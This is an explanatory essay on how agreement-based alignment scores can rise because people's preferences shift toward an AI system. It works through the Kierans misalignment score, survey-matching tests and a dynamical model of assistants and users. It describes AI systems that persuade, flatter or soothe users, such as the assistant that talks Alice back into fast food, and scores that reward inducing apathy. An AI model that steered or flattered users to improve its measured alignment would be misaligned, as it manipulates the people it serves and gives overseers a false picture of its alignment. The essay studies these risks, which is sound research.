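# Alignment Scores That Improve When People's Preferences Move Toward the AI System

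## How a score for agreement can rise because people changed

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act according to what people want or value. Researchers often measure how well aligned a system is by comparing its goals, values or outputs, such as answers and choices, with those of people. An agreement-based score is any measure of this kind, in which a closer match counts as better alignment.

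An agreement score rises when the system moves toward people, which is usually what its designers intend, but it rises just as much when people move toward the system. The final score does not show which of these happened. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that if alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects their agency can look the same as one that shapes what they come to want.

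### What the scores compare

Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, survey several measures of this kind. OpinionQA, a test for language models, compares the distribution of a model's answers with demographic groups' survey answers. Chatbot Arena pools anonymous votes between pairs of model outputs. Some studies of decision support count how often a user's final decision matches the system's suggestion. Hegemann and colleagues add their own 13-item questionnaire, in which people report how far an agent they have observed seems to understand and act on what matters to them.

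Whether a change in people can raise an agreement score depends on when researchers measure their preferences. Survey answers collected before a model existed cannot have shifted toward it, so until someone updates the survey, the model's score can rise only if the model changes. But a user's final decision comes after the model's suggestion, and a rating at the end of an interaction comes after the interaction may have changed the user. Scores based on these measures can rise because people changed.

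The measures also compare different things, and agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on another. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separated an AI advisor's recommendation from the values it cited as reasons. Participants could prefer an advisor that cited their own values even when it did not recommend the option those values favoured.

The things being compared need separate names. Take a woman who buys toothpaste with fluoride, an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Her preference, a comparison of one option with another, is for the fluoride tube over the one without it. Her belief, which may be right or wrong, is that fluoride prevents cavities. Her attitude, a view for or against one particular thing, is support for her town adding fluoride to the tap water. Behind all this is a value, her concern for health. *Attitudes and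 Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes values as abstract guiding principles that hold across situations, and attitudes as likes and dislikes toward specific objects.

Suppose a user's AI assistant recommends a toothpaste without fluoride, and after some weeks she prefers it too. She may have stopped believing that fluoride works, come to care more about natural products than about her teeth, or simply come to like the taste. Her ranking of toothpastes is the same in each case, so a score that compares only rankings rises by the same amount. Researchers often fail to distinguish values from preferences. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review of 94 papers on value alignment in which 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a proxy for values.

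### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI system are each rated from 0 to 10 on how strongly they favour a policy. The person starts at 2 and the system at 8, a gap of 6. After some months of use, the person is at 6 and the system at 7, a gap of 1. A score based on the current gap improves by 5.

Of that improvement, the system's movement from 8 to 7 accounts for 1 and the person's movement from 2 to 6 accounts for 4. In symbols, write *s* for the system's position and *h* for the human's, with 0 for the start and 1 for the end. As long as the two do not pass each other,

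(s₀ − h₀) − (s₁ − h₁) = (s₀ − s₁) + (h₁ − h₀) = 1 + 4 = 5.

Now hold the human side still. A baseline is a set of preferences that serves as the fixed point of comparison, and the simplest choice is the person's starting point, 2. Measured from there, the gap falls only from 6 to 5. The improvement of 1 is exactly the distance the system moved. Two other histories end with the same current gap, and the comparison with the starting point tells all three apart:

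| What happened | Person | System | Current gap | Gap from the person's starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move | 2 → 6 | 8 → 7 | 6 → 1 | 6 → 5 |
| Only the system moves | stays at 2 | 8 → 3 | 6 → 1 | 6 → 1 |
| Only the person moves | 2 → 7 | stays at 8 | 6 → 1 | 6 → 6 |

The person's 4-point change is a preference shift, meaning a change in preferences over time, whatever its cause. The induced shift is the part that would not have happened without the system. If the person would have drifted from 2 to 3 anyway, because of the news or a conversation with a neighbour, the induced shift is 3 points. Researchers cannot observe what the person's preferences would have been without the system, so they have to estimate them, usually from similar people who did not use it.

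Machine learning already has terms for this split. *Performative Prediction* (2023) reviews work on predictive models whose deployment changes the people they predict. A firm can reduce its prediction error by learning, which means fitting the model to the existing population, or by steering, which means pushing the population toward a state that permits a smaller error. *Performative Power* (2022) divides the final error along the same lines, into the error the new model would have made on the old population plus the change caused by the population's response. In the example above, the system ends 5 away from the person's original position, and the person's movement reduces that distance by 4, leaving an error of 1. A firm that minimises the final error directly will end with an error no larger than that of a firm that fits the old population, because it can both learn and steer.

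### Russell's early statement of the worry

In *Human Compatible* (2019), written for a general audience before chatbots were in wide use, the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this worry about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Designers typically build them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argued that a better way to maximise it than learning what each user likes and showing more of it is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and he blamed the process for a resurgence of fascism, among other things.

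Showing that a system has an incentive to change people's preferences takes far less evidence than showing that one has done so. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing ...*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences to make them more predictable, but doubted that existing ones did. Its author argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be small next to the noise and the easier gain from showing people what they already want to click. The post also distinguished new preferences from new information. A user who discovers a YouTube channel and then watches its next ten videos has become easier to predict, but may want the same things as before. One reply pointed to Facebook's experiments with using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for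 its notifications. It suggested that such a system might at least have the incentive, though its writer was unsure how far ahead the training needed to look.

Russell was more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, writing that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization. He also listed a more general open problem there, which is how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy. This is closer to the case of agreement-based scores, but the recommender case still differs because a user who becomes predictable has not necessarily moved toward any position of the system's own, and a recommender that counts clicks may not have one.

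### Three ways a score can favour influence

Russell's algorithm changes people because its training rewards the result. That is the most direct route. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate it with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health produced higher satisfaction than continual encouragement to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, she goes back to fast food, and in the end she really is satisfied. No one wrote an instruction to change Alice's mind. It was enough that the objective counted her later satisfaction and that the assistant's behaviour could affect it. (The formal definition of an incentive to influence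 compares the best-scoring behaviour with doing nothing.)

Selection can also favor influence when no version of an assistant was trained on agreement. A company might give each of ten such versions to a different group of users for a month, measure the gap between users and assistant at the end, and release the version with the smallest gap. A version that happened to pull its users toward its own views would have an advantage, so the company may select for influence without knowing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that whoever chooses which recommender system to deploy is implicitly choosing the internal states it will induce in users.

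The score can also rise through drift, when people's views move toward the system's for whatever reason and someone reports the smaller gap as better alignment. The report is misleading because it counts the movement as progress, but it doesn't reward the system for influencing people, since neither training nor the choice of model depended on the score. Training on the score or selecting models by it does reward influence, so drift becomes selection if a company starts using the score to choose its next model. The difference affects the remedy. A reward for influence calls for changing the objective or the rule for choosing models, while drift calls for interpreting the score better.

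### Look-alikes

A measured gap can also narrow while everyone's preferences stay the same. The most familiar cause is flattery, in which a chatbot agrees with its users more because it echoes each user's opinions. On the scale above, the system moves from 8 to 3, and a comparison with the person's starting point counts the whole change as improvement. Flattery may do harm of its own, but this comparison will not detect it.

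People may also change only what they report. Someone whose preference is still at 2 may answer 6 out of politeness, or because the question has changed. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that the way people are asked affects their answers. In classic experiments, people favoured a medical treatment when it was described by survival rates rather than the equivalent death rates, and stated preferences differ according to whether people choose between options, rate them or price them. They conclude that eliciting a preference helps to form it. If they are right, people do not always have a settled preference to report, and real change is harder to separate from reported change than the scale suggests. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses the same problem in moral judgments that people give at different times. It argues that later answers should count when participants were still working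 out what they thought, and points to methods that tolerate noisy feedback for other kinds of instability.

Finally, a score can rise because dissatisfied users leave, which can look as if people's preferences changed. Suppose a system sits at 8 and has ten users, five at 2 and five at 7. The average gap is 3.5. If the five at 2 leave, the average gap falls to 1, so the score improves even though neither the system nor any user has moved. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) includes this possibility in its model of assistants and their users, through a parameter that makes users more likely to stop using a misaligned assistant. To rule it out, a study has to keep measuring the same people, including those who quit.

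### Why the starting point is not always the right standard

A shift toward a system isn't always a fault, so a comparison with people's starting preferences can't show on its own whether something went wrong. Teachers and therapists, for example, try to change people. Kanwal and Tran note that moral education has aimed to shape desires since Aristotle, and that public health programmes treat a preference for smoking as a legitimate target. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, whose actions may shape how human values develop.

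A fixed baseline can also cause harm. The paper by Carroll and colleagues that describes Alice also describes Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. Its developers model Charlie's initial preferences and train the chatbot to satisfy them over the long run. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Changes in Charlie's preferences cannot raise a score measured against this fixed model, but training the chatbot to improve that score can hold him back. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem for the whole idea of alignment as matching a person's preferences, since it is unclear what matching means once those preferences have changed.

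A baseline comparison can therefore show how far the person moved but not whether the movement was good. That takes a separate test of legitimate change, such as whether the person would endorse the change if fully informed about it. Before any such judgment, there are four factual questions to ask about a given case:

1. Did people change? This needs measurements of the same people before and after, and some reason to think that the answers reflect more than the wording of the question.
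2. Did they move toward the system's own position? People can become more extreme, more predictable or more confused without coming any closer to it.
3. Did the system cause the movement? A before-and-after comparison cannot answer this. A comparison with similar people who did not use the system can, above all when chance decided who used it.
4. Did the score or the training reward it? A company may find that its chatbot persuades people although nothing in its training or selection favoured persuasion. It may equally find an objective that rewards persuasion in a system too weak to achieve it.

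For the person who went from 2 to 6, the answer to the first two questions is yes if the measurements are accurate. The numbers don't show what caused the change, and whether anything rewarded it depends on how the developers used the score.

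## A misalignment score for populations, and how persuasion or apathy lowers it

The earlier example measured the gap between one person and one system. In practice a system deals with many people, who also disagree with each other, and it may suit some better than others. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score for such populations. It treats every member, human or AI, as an agent and measures how often the agents' goals conflict. A lower score means less misalignment, so a fall in this score corresponds to a rise in the agreement-based scores described so far.

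### How the score works

The score covers one or more problem areas, such as grocery shopping. In each area an agent holds at most one goal. Every pair of goals has a conflict value from 0 to 1, the probability that the two are incompatible. Misalignment in an area is the probability that two different agents, drawn at random, hold conflicting goals.

If all the goals in an area exclude each other, calculating this is a matter of counting. Suppose there are *n* agents, of whom *n*₁ hold one goal and *n*₂ the other. Then

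misalignment = 2 × n₁ × n₂ / [n × (n − 1)].

The numerator is the number of ways to draw two agents with different goals, and the denominator is the number of ways to draw any two agents. The score is highest when the agents are divided evenly among the goals. In a large population, the maximum is close to 1/2 for two goals, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four.

Agents also care about some areas more than others, so each agent has a weight from 0 to 1 for each area. The full formula multiplies a pair's conflict value *c* by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights:

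contribution of a pair = c × √(w₁ × w₂).

Misalignment in the area is the average of this value over all pairs of agents, and overall misalignment is the average over all areas. Kierans and colleagues chose the geometric mean partly because it shrinks the contribution of a pair in which one agent cares a lot and the other hardly at all.

The idea comes from research on public controversy. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) defined contention as the probability that two people drawn at random hold conflicting stances on a topic. They argued that contention depends on the population, which would explain how a topic can be controversial while scientists insist that it isn't. In their survey data, contention over climate change was low among US scientists and high among US adults. Kierans and colleagues, including Dori-Hacohen, replaced stances with goals,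 added AI systems to the population, and allowed for partial conflict and for weights.

### What persuasion does to the score

Take 100 agents and two goals, A and B, that exclude each other. Ten of the agents are copies of an AI assistant, and all ten hold goal A. Of the 90 people, 40 hold A and 50 hold B. The paper does not contain this example, but its formula gives the following scores, with every weight set to 1:

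| What happens | Hold A | Hold B | No goal | Misalignment | Person–assistant pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.505 | 56% |
| All ten assistants switch to B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.485 | 44% |
| 30 people switch from B to A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.323 | 22% |
| 30 people switch from A to B | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0.323 | 89% |
| 30 people who held B stop caring | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.202 | 22% |

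If the assistants persuade 30 people to adopt their goal, misalignment falls from 0.505 to 0.323, though no assistant has changed. If instead all ten assistants adopt the goal that most people hold, it falls only to 0.485. Because 81% of all possible pairs consist of two people, the score mostly measures disagreement among people, and changing people is the most effective way to lower it.

The score falls just as far if 30 people switch the other way, from A to B, even though this moves them away from the assistants and raises the share of person–assistant pairs in conflict from 56% to 89%. So a fall in the population score doesn't show whether people moved toward the system's own position, which is the second of the four questions. Counting only person–assistant pairs would fix this, but it would not remove the loophole, because persuading 30 people to adopt A still cuts the share in conflict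 from 56% to 22%.

### What apathy does to the score

The last row of the table has the lowest score because, under the paper's rules, an agent with no goal in an area conflicts with nobody. A person who switches to goal A still conflicts with the 20 people who keep goal B. An assistant that makes people stop caring therefore does better on this measure than one that persuades them to adopt goal A. If every agent lost its goal, the score would be 0, which Kierans and colleagues interpret as perfect alignment.

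The measure of controversy already included this rule, which makes a large difference with real data. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues calculated contention for the 2016 US presidential election. Among people who voted for one of the two main candidates, it was 0.89, on a scale where an even split scores 1. When they counted the estimated 41% of eligible voters who stayed at home as having no stance, it fell to 0.31, because only about 35% of random pairs of eligible voters had both voted and no other pair could conflict. But someone who stays at home may have a firm preference and think that voting is pointless.

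Weights allow a more gradual version of the same effect. Kierans and colleagues apply their score to a customer, a large retailer and the retailer's recommender system. When the customer orders groceries, the three get on well. Late at night, however, the recommender leads the same customer to buy clearance holiday items that she doesn't need, and she ends up with guilt, wasted time and refunds to claim. For household goods her goal is to avoid impulse buying, the retailer's is to move inventory, and the recommender's is to make the value at checkout as high as possible. The paper's values give these contributions:

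| Pair | Conflict value | Weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.42. Misalignment for groceries is 0.09, and the overall score is 0.26.

Now suppose that after months of late-night offers the customer minds less, and her weight on avoiding impulse purchases drops from 0.6 to 0.1. This variation is not in the paper, but putting the new weight into its formula lowers household misalignment from 0.42 to about 0.22 and the overall score from 0.26 to 0.16, even though the recommender has not changed. To get the same result by changing the recommender, its designers would have to cut its conflict with her goal from 0.9 to about 0.12.

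The customer would still rather not buy the decorations, so she has not come to share the recommender's goal. She may have given up, or sensibly decided that a few cheap purchases aren't worth worrying about. The misalignment score falls by the same amount in both cases.

The geometric mean makes the effect larger. With an ordinary average of the two weights, household misalignment would fall from 0.43 to 0.32. Kierans and colleagues also saw the effect of low weights in their other case study, on self-driving cars and pedestrians. Even when they assumed complete conflict between the two, misalignment stayed low almost throughout because most of the weights were low. They confirmed the cause by setting the weights to their maximum.

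A partial remedy from the older work on controversy is to report conflict and importance separately. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues treated them as two dimensions of controversy, and *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of an AI system's answers on US political issues, also used contention without including importance in it. In the shopping case, the average conflict value would stay at 0.57 while the customer's weight fell, so a reader could see that she cared less but the conflict remained. Separate reporting would not help if a person had lost the goal altogether or adopted the system's goal.

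### Whether the authors' repairs are enough

Kierans and colleagues present the score as a description of how much conflict a population contains. It should fall in these examples, because if 30 people really do change sides, fewer pairs are in conflict. But the fall doesn't mean that the AI system has improved.

The paper does not train a system to lower the score, but it suggests that its approach could help in designing training methods that balance the preferences of several groups. It also suggests that policymakers could require new frontier models to reach certain alignment scores on a chosen set of preference data. Such a rule would make the score a condition for release. If the preference data came from people who already used a company's models, influencing those users would help the company meet the requirement.

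The paper's appendix lists several limits of the approach. It assumes a static snapshot of agents' goals, it leaves out power relations, and its rule about missing goals may fail when an agent's aim is to persuade. The appendix includes one possible remedy for the static snapshot and two for the persuasion problem.

Because the score is a static snapshot, they suggest measuring it repeatedly. That would show when misalignment fell, but not who moved or in which direction. For example, in Gallup polls on legalising marijuana, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues found low contention in the early 1970s, when fewer than 20% of Americans were in favour. Contention peaked around 2012, when support reached about half, and then began to fall as support kept growing. A 20/80 split and an 80/20 split have the same contention, so the scores alone don't show which side was winning.

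Repeated measurement is much more useful when researchers record each side's position. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had people debate controversial topics with a chatbot and measured both positions before and after. With a standard chatbot, the average gap fell from 3.46 to 1.71 on a five-point scale. The gap narrowed in 71 conversations; the chatbot moved more in 44 of them, and the person moved more in 22. Recording both positions still doesn't establish what caused people to move. Their answers changed by an average of 0.87 points in either direction, compared with 0.75 in a group that only read a fixed AI-written statement, and the difference was not statistically significant.

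One suggested fix for persuasion is to allow conflict between having no goal and having one. In the example with 100 agents, a conflict value of about 0.71 between "no goal" and each of the two goals would exactly cancel the fall caused by 30 people ceasing to care. A lower value would cancel only part of the fall, and a higher one would make the score rise. The formula doesn't determine which value is right, and the same penalty would apply to people who never had a goal in that area. In the paper's simulations, an agent without a goal also has a weight of 0. The full formula multiplies each conflict value by the square root of the product of the two agents' weights, so the result would be 0 whatever conflict value was assigned to the missing goal. The fix works only if agents without goals also receive some positive weight.

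The paper's other suggestion is to add goals about which goals people hold, such as "Mind my own business" and "Intervene where there is opportunity to do good". Suppose that in a second problem area all 90 people want nobody to try to change their minds, while the ten assistants aim to persuade. Misalignment in that area is 0.182. Averaging the two areas gives an overall score of 0.343 at the start and 0.253 after the assistants have persuaded 30 people in the first area. The objection to persuasion adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't offset the fall. If the assistants also persuade people to welcome persuasion, the overall score drops to 0.162.

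This repair also works only if someone records that the system has a goal of persuading people. In the shopping case, the recommender's only goal is a high checkout value, and the customer's growing indifference is a side effect.

The paper offers no remedy for the missing power relations. It mentions that some agents could be weighted more heavily than others, but advises against this because the score is meant to help align AI fairly. Heavier weighting would give more prominence to conflicts that involve an influential system, but it would not capture the system's ability to change what the other agents want. A comparison with the goals people reported before they used the system would remove the falls in the score in all these examples, but it would require adding a baseline to the formula.

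### Scores that match survey answers

Many tests of language models already have such a baseline in the form of earlier survey answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built one of them, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. For each question they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them. Their score is the average over all questions of

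1 − W / (N − 1),

where *N* is the number of answers and *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of shifting, counted in steps along the scale of answers, that turns one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means a perfect match. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and a model always gives the next answer down, the score is 2/3. If the model always gives the answer at the far end, the score is 0.

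*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. It used a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers. The Anthropic model it tested was closest to respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Some differences were still large. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of American respondents chose it.

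Neither team presented a high score as a goal in itself. Santurkar and colleagues described their dataset as a probe and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", and pointed out that closely matching some groups would mean matching racist views. Durmus and colleagues made no claim about how close the match should be and noted that opinions keep changing.

Later studies often ask the model to estimate how people would answer. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) had models write out the percentage of people they expected to choose each answer. They applied the OpinionQA formula to 144 questions from the World Values Survey, whose latest round covers 66 countries and regions, and GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. But a model can estimate public opinion well without agreeing with it. *Speak vs. Know*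 (2026) compares written percentages with the probabilities the model assigns to the answers. It finds that the percentages come closer to the shape of human opinion, while the probabilities reflect what the model would actually reply.

### What happens when the survey is rerun

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes reducing the mismatch between models and people through targeted fine-tuning, or further training on selected data, which changes only the model. But if researchers replace the old answers with new ones from people who have since used the model, the score could also improve because those people's preferences have moved toward the model's.

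In a hypothetical case, half of the public supports a policy and half opposes it. When asked directly, the model answers "support" with a probability of 90%, but it correctly estimates public support at 50%. Some years later, a new survey finds that 70% of people support the policy, while the model has not changed.

| What the survey is compared with | Score on the old survey | Score on the new survey |
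|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers (90% support) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The model's estimate of public opinion (50% support) | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The public has moved toward the model's own answers, so the score for those answers rises, while the score for the model's estimate falls because the estimate is out of date. Users mostly see the model's own answers, so influence on users is more likely to improve the score under the older method, which scores those answers.

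But a higher score after a new survey doesn't show that the model influenced anyone. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three successive rounds of the World Values Survey in a selection of countries, using 75 questions that appear in all three rounds. Both models matched the latest round best. The data from that round came out in 2022, and both models came out in 2025, so no respondent could have used either of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models absorbed recent opinion from online text and from the people who rated their answers during training.

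*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested for influence directly by polling 4,088 Americans before and after a conversation with one of six language models. Most participants discussed a few of 65 policy proposals for about ten minutes, while the control group talked about travel. Those who discussed the proposals changed their answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, by an average of 0.94 points on US political questions and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. These averages ignore direction, so they include opposing shifts that would partly cancel out in a survey's totals.

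Hewitt and colleagues compared participants' shifts with those in deliberative polls, where a sample of citizens discusses an issue with balanced information and expert advice, and found that the two tended to go in the same direction. They did not compare the shifts with the models' own positions, so the study does not show that the models would have scored better on a new survey. Participants' answers also became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. The researchers say that their benchmark, too, should not be a target for optimising models.

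New survey answers can also come from the AI systems themselves. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) examined seven online survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those run after ChatGPT's release than in those from before 2022. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform reported using language models for open-ended questions, and that the resulting answers were more alike than answers people wrote themselves. If respondents hand multiple-choice questions to a chatbot as well, a new survey's results will move toward the chatbot's answers even if nobody's opinion has changed. The risk is probably smaller for Pew's panel, which recruits by post from a random sample of addresses. Many of its members take part repeatedly,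 so researchers could follow the same people over time and compare those who use chatbots with those who don't.

If developers keep retraining a model on new surveys, its influence on people's opinions can feed back into its training data. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes earlier mathematical work on such a loop, in which a system's predictions change people's opinions and the system is then retrained on those opinions. Developers reward a model for changing people's answers if they also choose between models by how well each one matches its own users' new answers. Fitting a model to each new survey does not create this reward by itself, because the answers are already fixed by then.

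## A model of assistants and users who agree while both fall behind

Survey answers stay fixed between rounds, but a personal assistant with memory can revise its picture of the user after every conversation and may influence the user in the same conversation, so both sides of the comparison keep changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, models this situation mathematically. Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as control over how a single user's preferences develop, and Tomašev and colleagues extend this idea to a whole population. In their model, users and assistants can agree closely while both lag far behind the society around them.

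### The two equations

The model has three positions. *V* stands for the values a user currently holds, *M* for the assistant's model of those values, and *E* for the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best under current social conditions. *E* moves as conditions change, for instance because the population ages or a new technology arrives. In the simulations each position is a list of 60 numbers, but one number is enough to show how the model works:

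dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the user and the assistant move. The assistant moves toward the user at a learning rate λ. If λ is 0.1, the assistant corrects about a tenth of the gap at each step, so *M* is a kind of running average of the user's past values. The user moves toward the environment by learning from experience, at a rate *w*, and toward the assistant's model at a rate α.

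Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength". They reason that an assistant that sticks closely to its model of the user will earn trust and so have more effect on the user. But in the equations, α's only effect is to move the user toward the assistant. It therefore measures influence, as they accept in a footnote, and "pull" is a less misleading name for it.

### Under steady change the pull does not affect agreement

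Suppose the environment moves in one direction at a constant speed *v*. Eventually the user and the assistant move at the same speed, each some way behind. The assistant's speed is λ times the gap between it and the user, so the gap has to settle at

V − M = v / λ.

The pull does not appear in this formula. It does appear in the user's distance from the environment. To keep up, the user's learning has to supply the speed *v* and also cancel the backward pull, which is α times the gap. That requires a distance of

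E − V = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

With the paper's default values for the learning rate (0.1), the user's own learning (0.05) and the drift (0.002 per step), the formulas give these results:

| Pull (α) | Gap between user and assistant | User's distance from environment | Assistant's distance from environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

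All three assistants would get the same agreement-based score, although users of the third are six times as far from the environment as users of the first. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the combined error of user and assistant always grows with the pull, so within the model the best constant pull is as close to zero as possible.

### After a sudden change the pull improves agreement for a while

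When the environment jumps, agreement does depend on the pull. Write *G* for the gap between user and assistant, V − M, and *D* for the user's remaining distance from the environment, E − V. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = wD − (α + λ)G.

The user's learning opens the gap. It closes as the assistant catches up at a speed of λG and the user falls back at a speed of αG, where α is the strength of the pull. For a given *D* and *G*, a stronger pull therefore closes the gap faster. The user's retreat accounts for half of the closing when α is 0.1 and five sixths when α is 0.5.

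The distance *D* also depends on the pull, so it helps to follow a whole recovery. Suppose that everyone starts at 0 and the environment jumps to 1 and stays there. The paper does not include this example, but its equations give the following figures:

| Pull (α) | Largest gap | Gap after 20 steps | User's distance after 20 steps | Gap after 100 steps | User's distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
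| 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

After 20 steps, the assistant with the strongest pull has the best agreement score and the worst-adapted users. By step 100 the order of the scores has reversed, though the differences are small. The gap added up over the entire recovery is 1/λ, or 10, for every strength of pull, because the assistant must eventually cover the whole distance and always moves at λ times the gap. A strong pull therefore makes the gap smaller at first but makes it last much longer. A company that compared assistants soon after a change in social conditions and released the one with the smallest gap would be selecting for influence over users.

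The influence here mostly prevents change. Without any pull, a user would move from 0 to 0.63 after 20 steps. With a pull of 0.5, the user reaches only 0.20, and a before-and-after comparison would miss the 0.43 of movement that the pull prevented.

Tomašev and colleagues also ran simulations, by default with 1,000 user–assistant pairs, in which users explore at random and are drawn toward their neighbours in a social network. Utility, the model's measure of how well people do, falls as values move away from the environment. In one experiment the environment jumped by 0.8, and the researchers counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as the pull grew, and recovery times rose sharply when the pull was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1.

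Another run lasted 150 steps, with a jump of 1.5 at step 30. Users with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from the environment. The paper describes the second group as trapped, but its appendix proves that the effect of any shock in this model eventually dies away. With the stronger pull, the two equations at their default settings leave about 37% of the jump uncorrected at the end of the run, compared with 6% for the weaker pull. The remaining distance would then halve roughly every 89 steps, so these users are still recovering, but very slowly.

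### The trust trap

How much people use their assistant depends, in this model, only on the gap between their values and its model of them:

probability of use = exp(−γG²).

The parameter γ, 5 by default, sets how sensitive users are to a mismatch. Under the steady drift described above, the probability of use is 99.8% at every level of pull. After the jump from 0 to 1, its lowest value is 73% with no pull, 86% with a pull of 0.1 and 97% with a pull of 0.5. The users who are furthest behind have the least reason to leave, because their assistant still seems to understand them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

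The discussion describes a loop in which agreement builds trust, trust leads to more use, and more use gives the assistant more influence. The base equations leave out the last step, so the assistant pulls just as hard on someone who has almost given up on it. Use affects only how many tasks the assistant does for the user, and therefore how much its outdated model harms them. If the pull weakened as use fell, a large shock would partly free people from it, but a slow drift would hardly do so, because the gap would never grow large enough for them to leave.

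An extension of the model adds sycophancy, or flattery of the user. A sycophantic assistant hides part of the mismatch, which the model represents with an index *s* between 0 and 1:

probability of use = exp(−γ(1 − s)G²).

Under the same drift, an assistant that learns very slowly (λ = 0.005) has a gap of 0.4 and a 45% probability of use. If *s* is 0.9, that probability rises to 92%, although the true gap is the same. A score computed from *V* and *M* would not improve, but users' questionnaire ratings of how well the assistant understood their values probably would.

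Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found something similar among people who talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel. Those given a sycophantic version trusted it more, were more willing to use it again, and became more convinced that they were in the right. That chatbot endorsed what people thought at the time, whereas the assistants in the model hold on to an earlier view, so the experiment supports the link between apparent agreement and trust but not the rest of the trap.

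### Lock-in across a population

If most people used such assistants, a whole society could be slow to change its values. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but other writers use the term for something more lasting. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adopts a definition of global value lock-in under which the values of all powerful actors narrow to a much smaller set than was once possible and are very unlikely ever to move outside it. In the basic form of the DeepMind model, by contrast, people's values eventually catch up.

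Lock-in becomes more serious when the environment itself depends on what people value, as laws and institutions do. In a further extension, *E* moves partly under outside pressure and partly toward the population's average values, at a rate κ. Its final speed is then

outside speed / [1 + (κ / w)(1 + α / λ)].

With κ at 0.05 and the other values as before, society changes at half the outside speed if there is no pull, a third if the pull is 0.1, and a seventh if it is 0.5. The paper calls this "double stagnation", because users hold back the institutions they are supposed to adapt to. The pull now improves agreement permanently, because users have less to adapt to and the assistants can model them more accurately. The gap is still society's speed divided by λ, so it shrinks from 0.010 to 0.003 as the pull rises from 0 to 0.5.

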